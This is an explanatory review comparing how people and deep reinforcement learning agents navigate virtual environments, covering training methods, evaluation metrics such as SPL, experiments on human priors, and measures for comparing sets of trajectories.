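# Comparing how people and deep reinforcement learning agents navigate virtual environments

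## What is compared, and why equal scores are not enough

Navigating means picking a direction, avoiding obstacles and recognising the destination on arrival. Psychologists study how people do this in mazes, streets and on-screen virtual environments. Computer scientists use similar virtual environments to train artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and improve by trial and error. Several research groups have therefore set people and agents the same journey and recorded both, to find out whether they travel alike and, if so, whether they have learned the same thing.

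### One trip across a field

*Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), a study by psychologists at Macquarie University in Sydney, compares how people and a neural network cross the same virtual field. The field is a square 40 metres wide, enclosed by a brick wall. The target is a red cylinder at the far end, and blue cylinders stand in the way. People see the field from a first-person view, turn with the left and right arrow keys, and press the space bar to move forward at a fixed speed. If they bump into a blue cylinder, the trip restarts. An average crossing takes six seconds.

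The network and the program around it make up the *agent*. At each decision, the agent receives an *observation*, here a list of 46 numbers. Eleven imaginary beams fan out from the agent's position, and four numbers per beam record whether it meets the target, an obstacle, something else or nothing. The other two numbers give the direction and distance of the target. The network then outputs an *action*, which combines going forward or staying put with turning left, turning right or not turning. The *policy* is the rule that assigns each action a probability based on the observation, so the same agent can take slightly different paths on two attempts at the same trip. The policy consists of the network's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts.

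Each attempt is called an *episode*. In training, an episode ended when the agent touched the target or an obstacle, or after 30 seconds. The *reward*, a numerical score for the outcome, was +1 for reaching the target and −1 for hitting an obstacle or running out of time. The obstacles moved to new random positions for every episode, and training lasted five million steps. No one showed the agent a human path or told it which side of an obstacle to pass.

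An agent's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the *seed*. Two agents with the same design but different seeds finish with different weights and may behave differently, so researchers train several copies. The Macquarie group trained twenty, as did Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, whose participants and agents had to find their way through unfamiliar grids. Lan and colleagues note that their copies vary only through the starting weights and the maps each encountered. People also differ in patience, eyesight and hours spent on video games, so twenty seeds are not equivalent to twenty participants.

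### How training changes the policy

The obstacle-field agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as did many other agents that researchers have compared with people. In each round of PPO, the agent acts for a while under its current policy, and the program stores each observation, action and reward. The program then estimates each action's *advantage*, A, which is how much more reward followed the action than a value function predicted from that position. The value function is a part of the system that learns to predict future reward. Later reward usually counts for a little less than early reward, which favours quick arrivals. The program then adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

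The danger lies in overdoing it. A batch of experience is a small, noisy sample, and one large change can wreck a policy that was beginning to work. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by means of a ratio, r: the probability of the stored action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximises the average of

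min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy turned left with probability 0.5, and turning left paid off. Raising that probability to 0.6 improves the average. Raising it further brings no additional gain, so the incentive stops there. Had the turn gone badly, the incentive to avoid it would have stopped at 0.4. The program goes over the same batch a few times (three, for the obstacle field), discards it and collects another.

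Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε set to 0.2. It fell to −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty, because training on one task left the policy much worse than a random one.

PPO makes actions more likely when they are followed by more reward than expected, and it uses no information about how people behave. If the resulting paths look human, the resemblance must come from the task, the controls and the reward.

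The obstacle-field network uses only the current observation. That is enough when every observation includes the target's direction, but not when the agent needs information from earlier steps. A *recurrent* network has an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and feeds into the next. In the best-known design, long short-term memory (LSTM), this state includes a store called the cell state. Learned gates set how much of the old content to erase, how much of the new observation to write in, and how much to pass on for choosing an action. An agent with an LSTM can therefore act on a landmark it passed five steps ago.

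Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, tested how much such memory helps. Their agents had to find food and water and avoid predators on a grid of 96 by 96 squares, but could see only a window of 9 by 11 squares at a time. Performance dropped markedly when the researchers replaced the recurrent part (a simpler relative of the LSTM) with a network that had no memory.

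Memory also changes what "learning" means. Lan and colleagues gave their LSTM agents a new map in every training episode, a method called *meta-training*, and froze the weights before the test. Anything an agent learns about a test map must therefore be stored in its LSTM state, while the weights store a more general way of handling unfamiliar maps.

### What the usual scores leave open

Engineers judge a navigating agent mainly by its success rate, the share of episodes that end at the goal, and by the time or distance it needs. A working group that wanted a common yardstick combined success and distance in a single number. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, called it success weighted by path length, or SPL:

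SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls this measure a key metric.

Two of the working group's own examples show that agents can behave in visibly different ways and still get the same score. An agent that reaches the goal in half its episodes, always by the best path, scores 0.5, and so does one that reaches it every time by a path twice as long as necessary.

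SPL also ignores anything that does not lengthen the path. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that an agent can stop or turn on the spot without lowering its score. The shortest path may also be slower than a wide curve that needs no sharp turns. Measuring completion time accounts for these delays, but neither measure can distinguish passing a pillar on the left from passing it on the right when the two routes are equally long and equally quick.

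Trained agents do show such differences. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained some foraging agents that could see only the rows ahead of them. By the end of training, these agents scored about as well as agents that could see all around them, but they often searched in dense, local patterns that did not show up in the scores. *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) plots individual trajectories of agents exploring indoor scenes, because summary statistics miss part of the difference between them. One version moved in long, straight runs, while another turned often and spread over more of the floor.

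Agents can also reach their targets without moving like people. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, trained two agents that reliably reached their targets on a large video-game map. They then showed human judges pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and asked which was more likely to be the human. On average, the judges picked the person 84 per cent of the time against one agent and 77 per cent against the other. They were picking up on differences in movement that the success rate did not measure.

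### Paths, strategies and goals

"What the agent has learned" can mean the paths it produces, the strategy behind those paths, or the goal and the internal computation behind the strategy. Evidence about one of these is not enough to establish the others.

Paths are the easiest to observe. The game software records positions many times a second (50 times, in the obstacle field), and this series of positions is called a *trajectory*. Enough trajectories from people and agents will show whether the two groups take the same routes and how far apart the routes are, but not why.

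A *strategy* is the kind of information a navigator uses to choose the next move. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* (Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber, 2020) lists three ways to reach a goal: follow a cue that marks it, repeat a known sequence of actions, or consult an internal map. Someone who walks directly to a café may have spotted the sign, memorised the turns or pictured the neighbourhood. The walk looks the same in each case, so telling the strategies apart requires changing something, such as covering the sign or starting the walk from another corner.

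Experiments on agents follow the same logic. Researchers can turn the navigator round before it sets off. Actions defined by the surroundings ("go north") then still lead to the same spot, whereas actions defined by the body ("go left") lead somewhere else. *Navigation task and action space* sets out this contrast for deep reinforcement learning agents. Researchers can also take an input away. In *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026) trained agents with both a camera image and an arrow-like signal that gave the goal's distance and direction. Some had both inputs throughout training and others lost one or the other from time to time, but all of them learned the task. When the researchers then switched off one input, the agents that had trained with interruptions still navigated almost perfectly, while those that had always trained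 with both succeeded only some of the time. The two groups depended on their inputs differently, which their success with both inputs on had not shown.

Lan and colleagues designed the controls to give some indication of whether a direction or a known place guided each move. At each step, a participant or agent could choose either an arrow or a picture of the neighbouring square.

Researchers can know an agent's strategy without knowing its goal. If the target has always stood by the far wall, a policy that heads for the target and a policy that heads for the wall produce the same trips. Researchers can tell the two policies apart only by putting the target somewhere new. An agent that then travels competently to the wall shows *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that the goal it pursues matched the intended one only during training.

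Researchers can study an agent's computation by examining its network directly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could estimate an agent's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future from its recurrent state. That shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Switching off parts of the network gives stronger evidence. Lan and colleagues did this with small groups of units, and losing the units tied to choosing arrows harmed performance most on trips where arrows were the only option. Researchers cannot do this to human participants, so claims about people's inner workings have to rest on behaviour, brain recordings and experiments on animals. The comparison is therefore uneven at this level.

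### Who needs to know what

How deep a comparison has to go depends on its purpose. Video game makers, one of the groups Devlin and colleagues have in mind, want characters that move believably. Only the paths matter to them, because players never see the computation behind those paths.

People who work or walk beside an agent need to anticipate its next move, which depends on its decisions as well as its steering. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 62 students herd virtual cows into a circle with an artificial partner. Every partner steered by the same fixed model of human movement, and only the rule for choosing the next cow varied. Partners that followed a rule derived from human players kept closest to the paths typical of human pairs. Partners that had learned to choose cows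 with PPO, by playing against copies of themselves, scored 0.118 lower on a 0 to 1 scale of overlap with those paths. Since all the partners steered by the same model, their different choices alone were enough to make their paths less human. The students' own paths showed no reliable difference between kinds of partner, so the experiment gives no sign that the less human choices disturbed how people moved.

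To predict how an agent will behave somewhere it has never been tested, we need to know its strategy and its goal. A score only measures performance under the conditions of the test. When Vijayabaskaran and Cheng removed one of two inputs, some agents failed, although nothing in their performance with both inputs had indicated that they would.

An agent must resemble a living navigator most closely when it serves as a model of one. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng used their agent to propose why rats with a damaged sense of balance sometimes learn to find a hidden platform faster than healthy rats. They suggested that a noisy signal can be worse than none. Such an explanation works only if the agent navigates the same way as the animal. Lan and colleagues instead used their agents to check whether human habits are efficient. The agents were trained only to reach the goal in few steps, and they ended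 up using much the same mix of directions and landmarks as people did. This suggests that the human mix is close to the best available, provided the agents came close to the best policy and their built-in memory limits resemble those of people.

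## Setting people and agents the same task

People and agents may behave differently because of what the agent has learned or because of how researchers ran the test. An agent that receives the exact distance to its target, or has practised for weeks, may take a shorter path than a person even if its navigation strategy is no better. Before attributing a difference to the agent's learned policy, researchers have to check what each side could perceive, do and remember, what its goal was, how much it had practised, and which people took part. Similar behaviour needs the same checks, because an advantage given to one side can hide a weakness in how it navigates.

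### What each side perceives

People in the obstacle field looked at a screen and had to judge the target's direction and distance by eye, while the agents in the main comparison received the exact values. *Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* also describes agents trained on two other kinds of input. Five agents learned from the first-person view itself, shrunk to 80 by 144 coloured pixels. Another set received the eleven beams but not the target's direction and distance.

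The pixel agents, which had roughly the participants' view and were not given the exact target position, behaved much like the agents with beams and target position. Access to the exact position is therefore unlikely to explain the main results. The pixel agents did need an easier start, with only four obstacles in the field for the first 1.5 million of their five million training steps, so that they reached the target often enough to learn from it.

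The agents that had only beams took more variable paths, partly because they had to search for the target whenever no beam touched it. If the five beams on each side span 45 degrees, neighbouring beams are nine degrees apart. At ten metres, that leaves a gap of about 1.6 metres, wide enough to miss the half-metre target. People always knew where the target was and never searched, so the researchers left these agents out of the comparison. Human paths varied more than those of the main agents, and including the searching agents would have narrowed that difference for a reason unrelated to how people steer.

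Even when the agent's input matches the screen, people may move differently at a screen than on foot. To address this, the researchers relied on an experiment by Fink, Foo and Warren (2007), who had people walk to a goal past an obstacle in matched real and virtual environments. People walked more slowly in the virtual environment, left more room around the obstacle and swung out further, most likely because they were less sure where it stood. The paths still had similar shapes, and a steering model fitted the paths in both environments with the same parameter values. This reasonably supports studying path shapes in virtual rooms, but it is weaker support for the obstacle field, where people pressed keys and moved at ten metres a second, about the pace of an Olympic sprinter.

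### Controls

The obstacle-field agents had the same options as a person at the keyboard. But keys are either up or down, which might have shaped the human paths. To test this, the researchers had twenty people do the task twice in the laboratory, once with the keyboard and once with a joystick, which allows finer control. For each device, they marked out the band that contained the middle 95 per cent of the laboratory paths. The average path of the online participants stayed entirely inside this band for both devices in every layout.

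The same check compared taking part online, on one's own computer, with taking part in a laboratory. The check is lenient because the band is wide wherever people vary a lot, and an average can lie inside it even if individuals steer quite differently. The result rules out a large shift in the typical path, but not differences in how smoothly people turned.

Researchers who compared children with agents in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional maze program, gave both the same controls.

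### Memory and goals

The obstacle-field network has no memory between time steps, whereas each participant crossed every assigned layout six times and could remember what had worked. This difference probably matters little when the target is in plain view, but it matters a great deal in tasks like the foraging game of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose agents did much worse without their recurrent part. An agent's memory can also be too good for a fair comparison, which is why Lan and colleagues made their agents' memory for landmarks noisy.

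People and agents must also have the same goal. The researchers told the obstacle-field participants to reach the target as quickly as possible without hitting anything, and paid them the same however long they took. The instructions were close to what the agents' reward encouraged, but the participants may have had a weaker incentive to save time than the agents, whose reward shrank with delay.

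Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, showed how misleading a comparison can be when the goals differ. They gave 30 people a very simple game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that acted at random collected almost four times as much reward, even though it had no skill at navigating and the players had done well at the task they thought they had been given.

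In tests that compare people with language models, the people often get more information about the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

### Practice and the choice of individuals

Practice is the hardest thing to match between people and agents. Participants in the obstacle field made five successful practice crossings and then 108 more, about 11 minutes of movement at six seconds per crossing. The agents trained for five million steps, which is about 139 hours if each step was one decision and they made ten decisions a second.

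Giving people 139 hours of practice is impractical, and an agent stopped after 11 minutes would have learned almost nothing. Researchers can instead compare each side with its own earlier performance. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues did this with 15 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). Their agents had trained on 200 million frames, about 926 hours at the console's 60 frames a second. About 130 people practised for 10 to 15 minutes. Both sides then played the original game and an altered, usually easier, version. For example, the cars stood still in the altered version of *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken has to cross a road.

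People scored higher on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, while the best standard agent lost more than half its score in 10 of them. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the design favoured people in two ways. They always played the altered version last, after another 15 minutes on the original, so some of their improvement may have come from practice, while the agents had stopped learning. The researchers also chose games in which most agents were already known to do worse on the altered version and in which they expected people to do as well or better.

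The choice of which people and which trained agents to compare can also bias a comparison. Blüml and colleagues had at least eight people per game but typically three trained copies of each agent, too few to show how much the outcome of training varies. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), complains that critics examine the machine closely and the human comparison group hardly at all. He calls the resulting bias *anthropofabulation*, in which critics measure the machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. Using a sample of real players who get lost and bump into things guards against this, provided the researchers report those failures too.

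### An experiment with disguised objects

Two players with equal practice at a game may still bring very different knowledge to it. A person who has never seen a game still knows that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. Psychologists and computer scientists call this earlier knowledge a *prior*. To measure how much priors help, Dubey and colleagues altered a game so that players could not rely on them.

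In one study, forty people played a small game in which a robot climbs platforms to reach a princess. They finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable objects and took about two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement learning agent needed about four million actions for either version.

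The main experiment used a larger game. The player had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing the layout or the shortest solution. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played twice. The players knew the controls and that they should finish quickly, but the researchers did not tell them the goal.

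| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
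| Textured space, and every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks of various colours | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this visual knowledge hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Players lost more time when they could not tell where the objects were than when they could not tell what the objects were. A plain block still stands out as something worth visiting, but decoys remove that clue. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to nearly three minutes.

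The 20 minutes for the hardest version may be an underestimate. Many players gave up, even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes.

To test whether the disguises had simply made the screen harder to read, Dubey and colleagues gave similar disguises to an agent that started with no knowledge of games. They used versions of the small game because the large one was too hard for the agents of 2018. The agent earned an extra "curiosity" reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. Plain blocks, decoys and textured space made no significant difference to its learning time, but drawing every platform and ladder differently nearly doubled it. The researchers attributed the slowdown to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image and so has a built-in prior that things that look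 alike are alike.

This control supports the main conclusion, with two reservations. People and agents played games of different sizes. Each agent result is also an average over five successful training runs, so it would not show whether a disguise caused more runs to fail.

Later researchers have adapted the method to systems that have prior knowledge. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text, to choose which moments a game-playing agent should learn from. Drawing keys as lava, or replacing every object with an abstract pattern, slowed the agent's learning and lowered its final success rate, even though only the vision-language model received the altered pictures. *TextAtari* (2025) has language models play Atari games from written descriptions and includes a condition that obscures the meaningful terms. Neither paper repeats the experiment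 with people, but both show that the 2018 contrast between people with priors and agents with almost none no longer applies to every agent.

### Performance and competence

The players who struggled among the decoys still knew what a key is for but could not use that knowledge. Cognitive scientists call what someone knows or is able to do *competence*, and what they do on a particular occasion *performance*. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people who know the grammar of a long sentence still stumble over it when they run out of working memory.

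Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish what a machine knows from how it performs, as psychologists do with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which shows that their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Firestone suspects that game agents likewise play oddly in part because they may see the whole map and react faster than any person.

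Firestone recommends three kinds of adjustment, each with an example from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. When researchers designed the changes to fool networks that received pictures through a model of the human retina, the altered pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly.
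- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label meaningless patterns as, say, a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the network's own list of labels picked the same label more often than chance.
- Fit the test to each side. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. With patches chosen by testing the network, it failed suddenly too.

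Some differences between people and networks remain after accounting for the limits placed on each. Nine image networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Limited vision or a restricted list of answers could not explain the failure, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference in competence, at least for networks of that design.

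Equal constraints can produce agreement as well as reveal it. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) revisited the experiment with the meaningless patterns, offering people four labels for each of ten images. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. When the alternatives also suited the image (a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for an orange curve that the network called a volcano), agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, where guessing would have given 25. With random alternatives, people had mostly been ruling out silly answers. The network was more than 99 per cent confident with a thousand labels to choose from.

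If the walls of a maze leave only two routes to the goal, a person and an agent will often take the same one, even if they choose it in different ways.

Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, object to looking for human likeness in deep neural networks. They agree that a comparison means little if people and networks take different tests, but they think researchers often do not know which human traits a model should reproduce. They think researchers would learn more by studying networks as a separate species. Networks that recognise objects mainly by texture, for example, show that good recognition is possible with little use of shape.

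It makes sense for navigation studies to test both an agent given the target's exact coordinates and an agent limited to what is on the screen, and to report both results. The first shows what is possible with the coordinates, and the second shows whether agents still differ from people without them.

### A checklist, with an invented study

Suppose that 60 people and five agents cross a virtual warehouse to a marked crate 30 metres east and 30 metres north of the start. The warehouse contains a few boxes, but none blocks the shortest path. The agents' paths average 44 metres and the people's average 63 metres. The researchers conclude that the agents are better at planning. A reader could ask them the following questions.

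- What could each side perceive? The agents received the crate's coordinates, while people had to spot it from a first-person view. The authors should train some agents on the screen image and see whether the gap remains.
- What could each side do? People had four arrow keys, for north, south, east and west. The agents could also move diagonally. The shortest possible path was therefore 60 metres for people and 42.4 for agents. People went 5 per cent over their minimum and agents 4 per cent, so the controls account for nearly all of the 19-metre gap.
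- What could each side remember? The crate never moved, and people made ten trips each. The agents' memory was wiped after every trip. Moving the crate each time would remove the advantage people had.
- What was each side trying to do? People heard only that they should find the crate, and received a flat fee. The agents lost 0.01 points for every step. A bonus for short paths would give people the same reason to avoid detours.
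- How much practice did each side have? The agents trained for ten million steps. People averaged 65 metres on their first five trips and 61 on their last five. By then they were less than 2 per cent over their minimum, which is better than the agents managed.
- Who is missing from the averages? The authors trained eight agents and left out three that never learned to reach the crate. All 60 people reached it. Path length alone hides a failure rate of three in eight.
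- Is the conclusion about performance or competence? "Better at planning" is a claim about competence. The figures show only that agents able to cut corners covered less ground than people who could not.

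## Measuring the difference between two sets of paths

Once people and agents have done the same task, researchers need to quantify the difference between the two sets of trajectories. They use several measures, and the choice of measure can determine the result. *Ecological Data Reveal Imbalances in Collision Avoidance Due to Groups' Social Interaction* (2024) illustrates this by applying several measures of deviation from a straight line to seven artificial paths. Three different paths ranked as the most deviant, depending on the measure.

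### An example with two routes

Suppose ten people each cross a virtual room once. A crate two metres wide stands in the middle, directly between the start and the goal. Five people pass it on the left and five on the right. Researchers record each person's distance from the centre line at four points. The people who go left are 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 metres to the left of the line at those points, and the people who go right are equally far to the right of it.

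Three agents then make ten trips each.

- The left agent always passes on the left, slightly closer to the crate than people do: 1.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 1.25 metres from the line.
- The mixed agent follows the two human routes exactly, five times each.
- The straight agent keeps to the centre line and goes through the crate, which a bug has made passable.

Only the mixed agent reproduces the people's set of paths. The left agent takes the route that half of the people took, and the straight agent takes a route that nobody took. A good measure should distinguish between all three agents.

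### Sideways distance and the human band

The simplest measure is the average sideways distance between two trajectories, a and b:

d(a, b) = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Researchers divide the length of the room into n bins, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the sideways positions of the two trajectories in bin i. *Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses 160 bins, each 20 centimetres deep. To compare humans with agents, researchers average d over every pair of one human and one agent trajectory.

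In the example, the left agent is 0.25 metres from the people who went left and 3.75 metres from those who went right, an average of 2 metres. The mixed agent is 0 metres from half of the people and 4 metres from the other half, which also averages 2. The straight agent is 2 metres from everyone. The measure gives all three agents the same score because moving closer to one human route means moving the same distance away from the other.

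The measure also leaves out speed and pauses, since the bins mark places rather than times. It works only if navigators keep moving forward, because someone who doubles back has two sideways positions in the same bin.

The human 95 per cent band starts from the spread of human positions. In each bin, researchers find the positions below which 2.5 per cent and 97.5 per cent of the human trajectories lie. Call these limits Lᵢ and Uᵢ, and call the agents' average position āᵢ. The score is

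share inside = (number of bins where Lᵢ < āᵢ < Uᵢ) / n

Beside the crate, the band stretches from 2.5 metres left to 2.5 metres right, so it includes the crate. All three agents score 100 per cent. The mixed agent's left and right trips cancel out, so its average path runs through the crate, as does the average path of the ten people.

Van Kreveld, Löffler and Staals (2015), in *Central Trajectories*, warn that an average path can show behaviour found in none of the original paths. They build a representative path from pieces of real ones, switching between paths only where they are close together. This would keep the path out of the crate, but a single path still cannot show that people used two routes.

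The obstacle-field researchers therefore also sorted the trajectories by hand and counted each distinct route round the obstacles that at least 10 per cent of a group's trajectories took. By this count, the people and the mixed agent had two routes and the left agent had one. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* instead plots the human path against trajectories from many runs of a model that chooses with some randomness. It uses many runs because passing an obstacle on the left may be almost exactly as good as passing it on the right, so the model's single best path can end up on the other side from the person's.

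### Differences in pace

Two people can follow the same path at different speeds. Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares their paths without penalising this. It matches every point on one trajectory to at least one point on the other, keeps both in order, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance. A program fills in a table, cell by cell:

D(i, j) = d(aᵢ, bⱼ) + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) )

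Here d(aᵢ, bⱼ) is the distance between point i of one trajectory and point j of the other, and the last cell of the table holds the DTW distance.

Suppose one walker is 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres from the start after successive seconds. Another stops for a second and is at 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8 metres. Compared second by second, they are two metres apart in the third and fourth seconds. DTW matches the first walker's 4 to both of the second walker's 4s, so the DTW distance is zero. This is useful for comparing the shapes of paths, but it ignores the pause, which might have shown where the walker was unsure of the way.

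The total also grows with the number of points, so researchers usually scale it. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), for example, divides it by the length of the reference path and a distance tolerance. In the crate example, everyone moves at the same pace, so DTW is 2 metres per matched pair for every agent, the same as the sideways distance.

Adding up or averaging the distances between two paths can hide a short detour, but the Fréchet distance reveals it. If a person and a dog each walk along one of the paths without turning back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both of them finish. *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment to Facilitate Strategic Multi-Agent Planning Research* (2025) replayed human movements from a shooting game through a network of fixed points and compared the replays with the originals. The average distance was 0.443 metres,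 but the Fréchet distance was 5.36 metres, which the researchers attribute to occasional detours where the network had few points.

### Comparing whole sets

The measures so far compare two paths at a time, or reduce a group to its average. The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, compares whole sets. Picture each of n human trajectories as a heap holding 1/n of the earth, and each of m agent trajectories as a hole with room for 1/m. The distance is the least work needed to fill the holes:

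W = min Σ Tᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from heap i to hole j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between those two trajectories, and every heap must end up empty and every hole full. The mixed agent's trips match the human ones exactly, so W is 0. For the left agent, half of the earth moves 0.25 metres and half moves 3.75, which gives 2 metres. The straight agent also gets 2 metres, so this measure identifies the mixed agent but cannot separate the other two.

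The Wasserstein distance failed in a similar way on real data. *MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of simulated agents to swap places around a central obstacle by imitating demonstrations that covered six ways of doing it. A simple network learned roughly the average of the routes and hit the obstacle in 98 of 100 runs. For one agent in the pair, the network's paths had a Wasserstein distance of 1.72 from the demonstrations, almost the same as the 1.74 for a method that hit the obstacle once. For the other agent, the better method did have the smaller distance, 1.20 compared with 1.93 for the network.

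The result also depends on what the sets contain. Dong and colleagues used whole trajectories. If the sets contain single positions instead, the order of those positions is lost, and an agent that walked a human route backwards would score zero, meaning no difference.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a similarity score, k, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones:

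MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two paths drawn at random from one group, and y and y′ are two drawn from the other. The formula compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between them. Suppose k is 1 when two paths pass the crate the same way and 0 otherwise. Two paths from the people match half the time, two from the left agent always match, and a person's path matches the left agent's half the time. The left agent's MMD is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The MMD is 0 for the mixed agent and 1.5 for the straight agent.

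A map of the places people commonly visit gives yet another ranking. Researchers divide the floor into cells and mark those that people often passed through. In its simplest form, the score is

overlap = marked cells visited / all cells visited

With cells one metre wide, the left agent's recorded positions all fall in cells that people used.

| Measure | Left agent | Mixed agent | Straight agent |
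|---|---|---|---|
| Average sideways distance from people | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Average path inside the human band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 m | 0 m | 2 m |
| MMD | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Overlap with places people visited | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) distinguishes all three agents here only because the kernel k compares paths by which side of the crate they pass. With a kernel based on speed, MMD would have ranked the agents equally.

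### Distance within each group

An average distance of 2 metres between agents and people, in a room with one crate, should be compared with the distances among the people themselves. The ten people form 45 pairs, and in 25 of them the two people passed the crate on different sides, 4 metres apart. The average over all pairs is 2.2 metres, so the left agent is on average closer to the people than they are to each other, even though it never uses one of their two routes. If everyone had passed on the right within a few centimetres of each other, an average distance of 2 metres would have been a clear difference.

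*Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports the distance between human and agent paths, as well as the distances among human paths and among agent paths. It excludes pairs of trips by the same participant because people tend to repeat their own paths, which would make the human group look more uniform than it is.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, build the human variation into the score:

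score = 1 − (A − H) / (R − H)

A is the distance between agent and human trajectories, H is the distance among human trajectories, and R is the distance between a random agent's trajectories and human ones. An agent that is as close to people as they are to each other scores 1, and a random agent scores 0. The score makes different tasks comparable, but it has the same faults as the distance it uses. If a random agent were 5 metres from the people in the crate example, all three agents would score 1.08 using average sideways distance, including the one that goes through the crate.

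Guo and colleagues applied this scoring to DTW and Wasserstein distances for a simulated robot hand, and found that a more humanlike agent can be less successful. In a hammering task, an agent restricted to short sequences of movements learned from people scored 0.92 for the likeness of its actions to theirs but never drove the nail in, while an unrestricted agent scored 0.37 and succeeded every time. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*. With one of the three learning algorithms they tried, they raised both the average DTW score, from 0.56 to 0.62, and the success rate, from 52 to 61 per cent.

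### Two players in forty mazes

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, turned MMD into a statistical test and used it to compare two human players with two artificial ones. All four went through the same 40 randomly generated mazes, collecting tokens while avoiding enemies and the edge of the platform. One artificial player was trained by PPO and sensed its surroundings through imaginary beams. The other followed a script that had the location of every token and used a built-in map of the walkable floor to reach the nearest one.

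The usual scores did not show which players were human. The two people and the script collected every token, and the trained agent collected 96 per cent. The people bumped into walls 0.75 and 0.46 times per maze segment, compared with 0.81 for the trained agent and 0.16 for the script.

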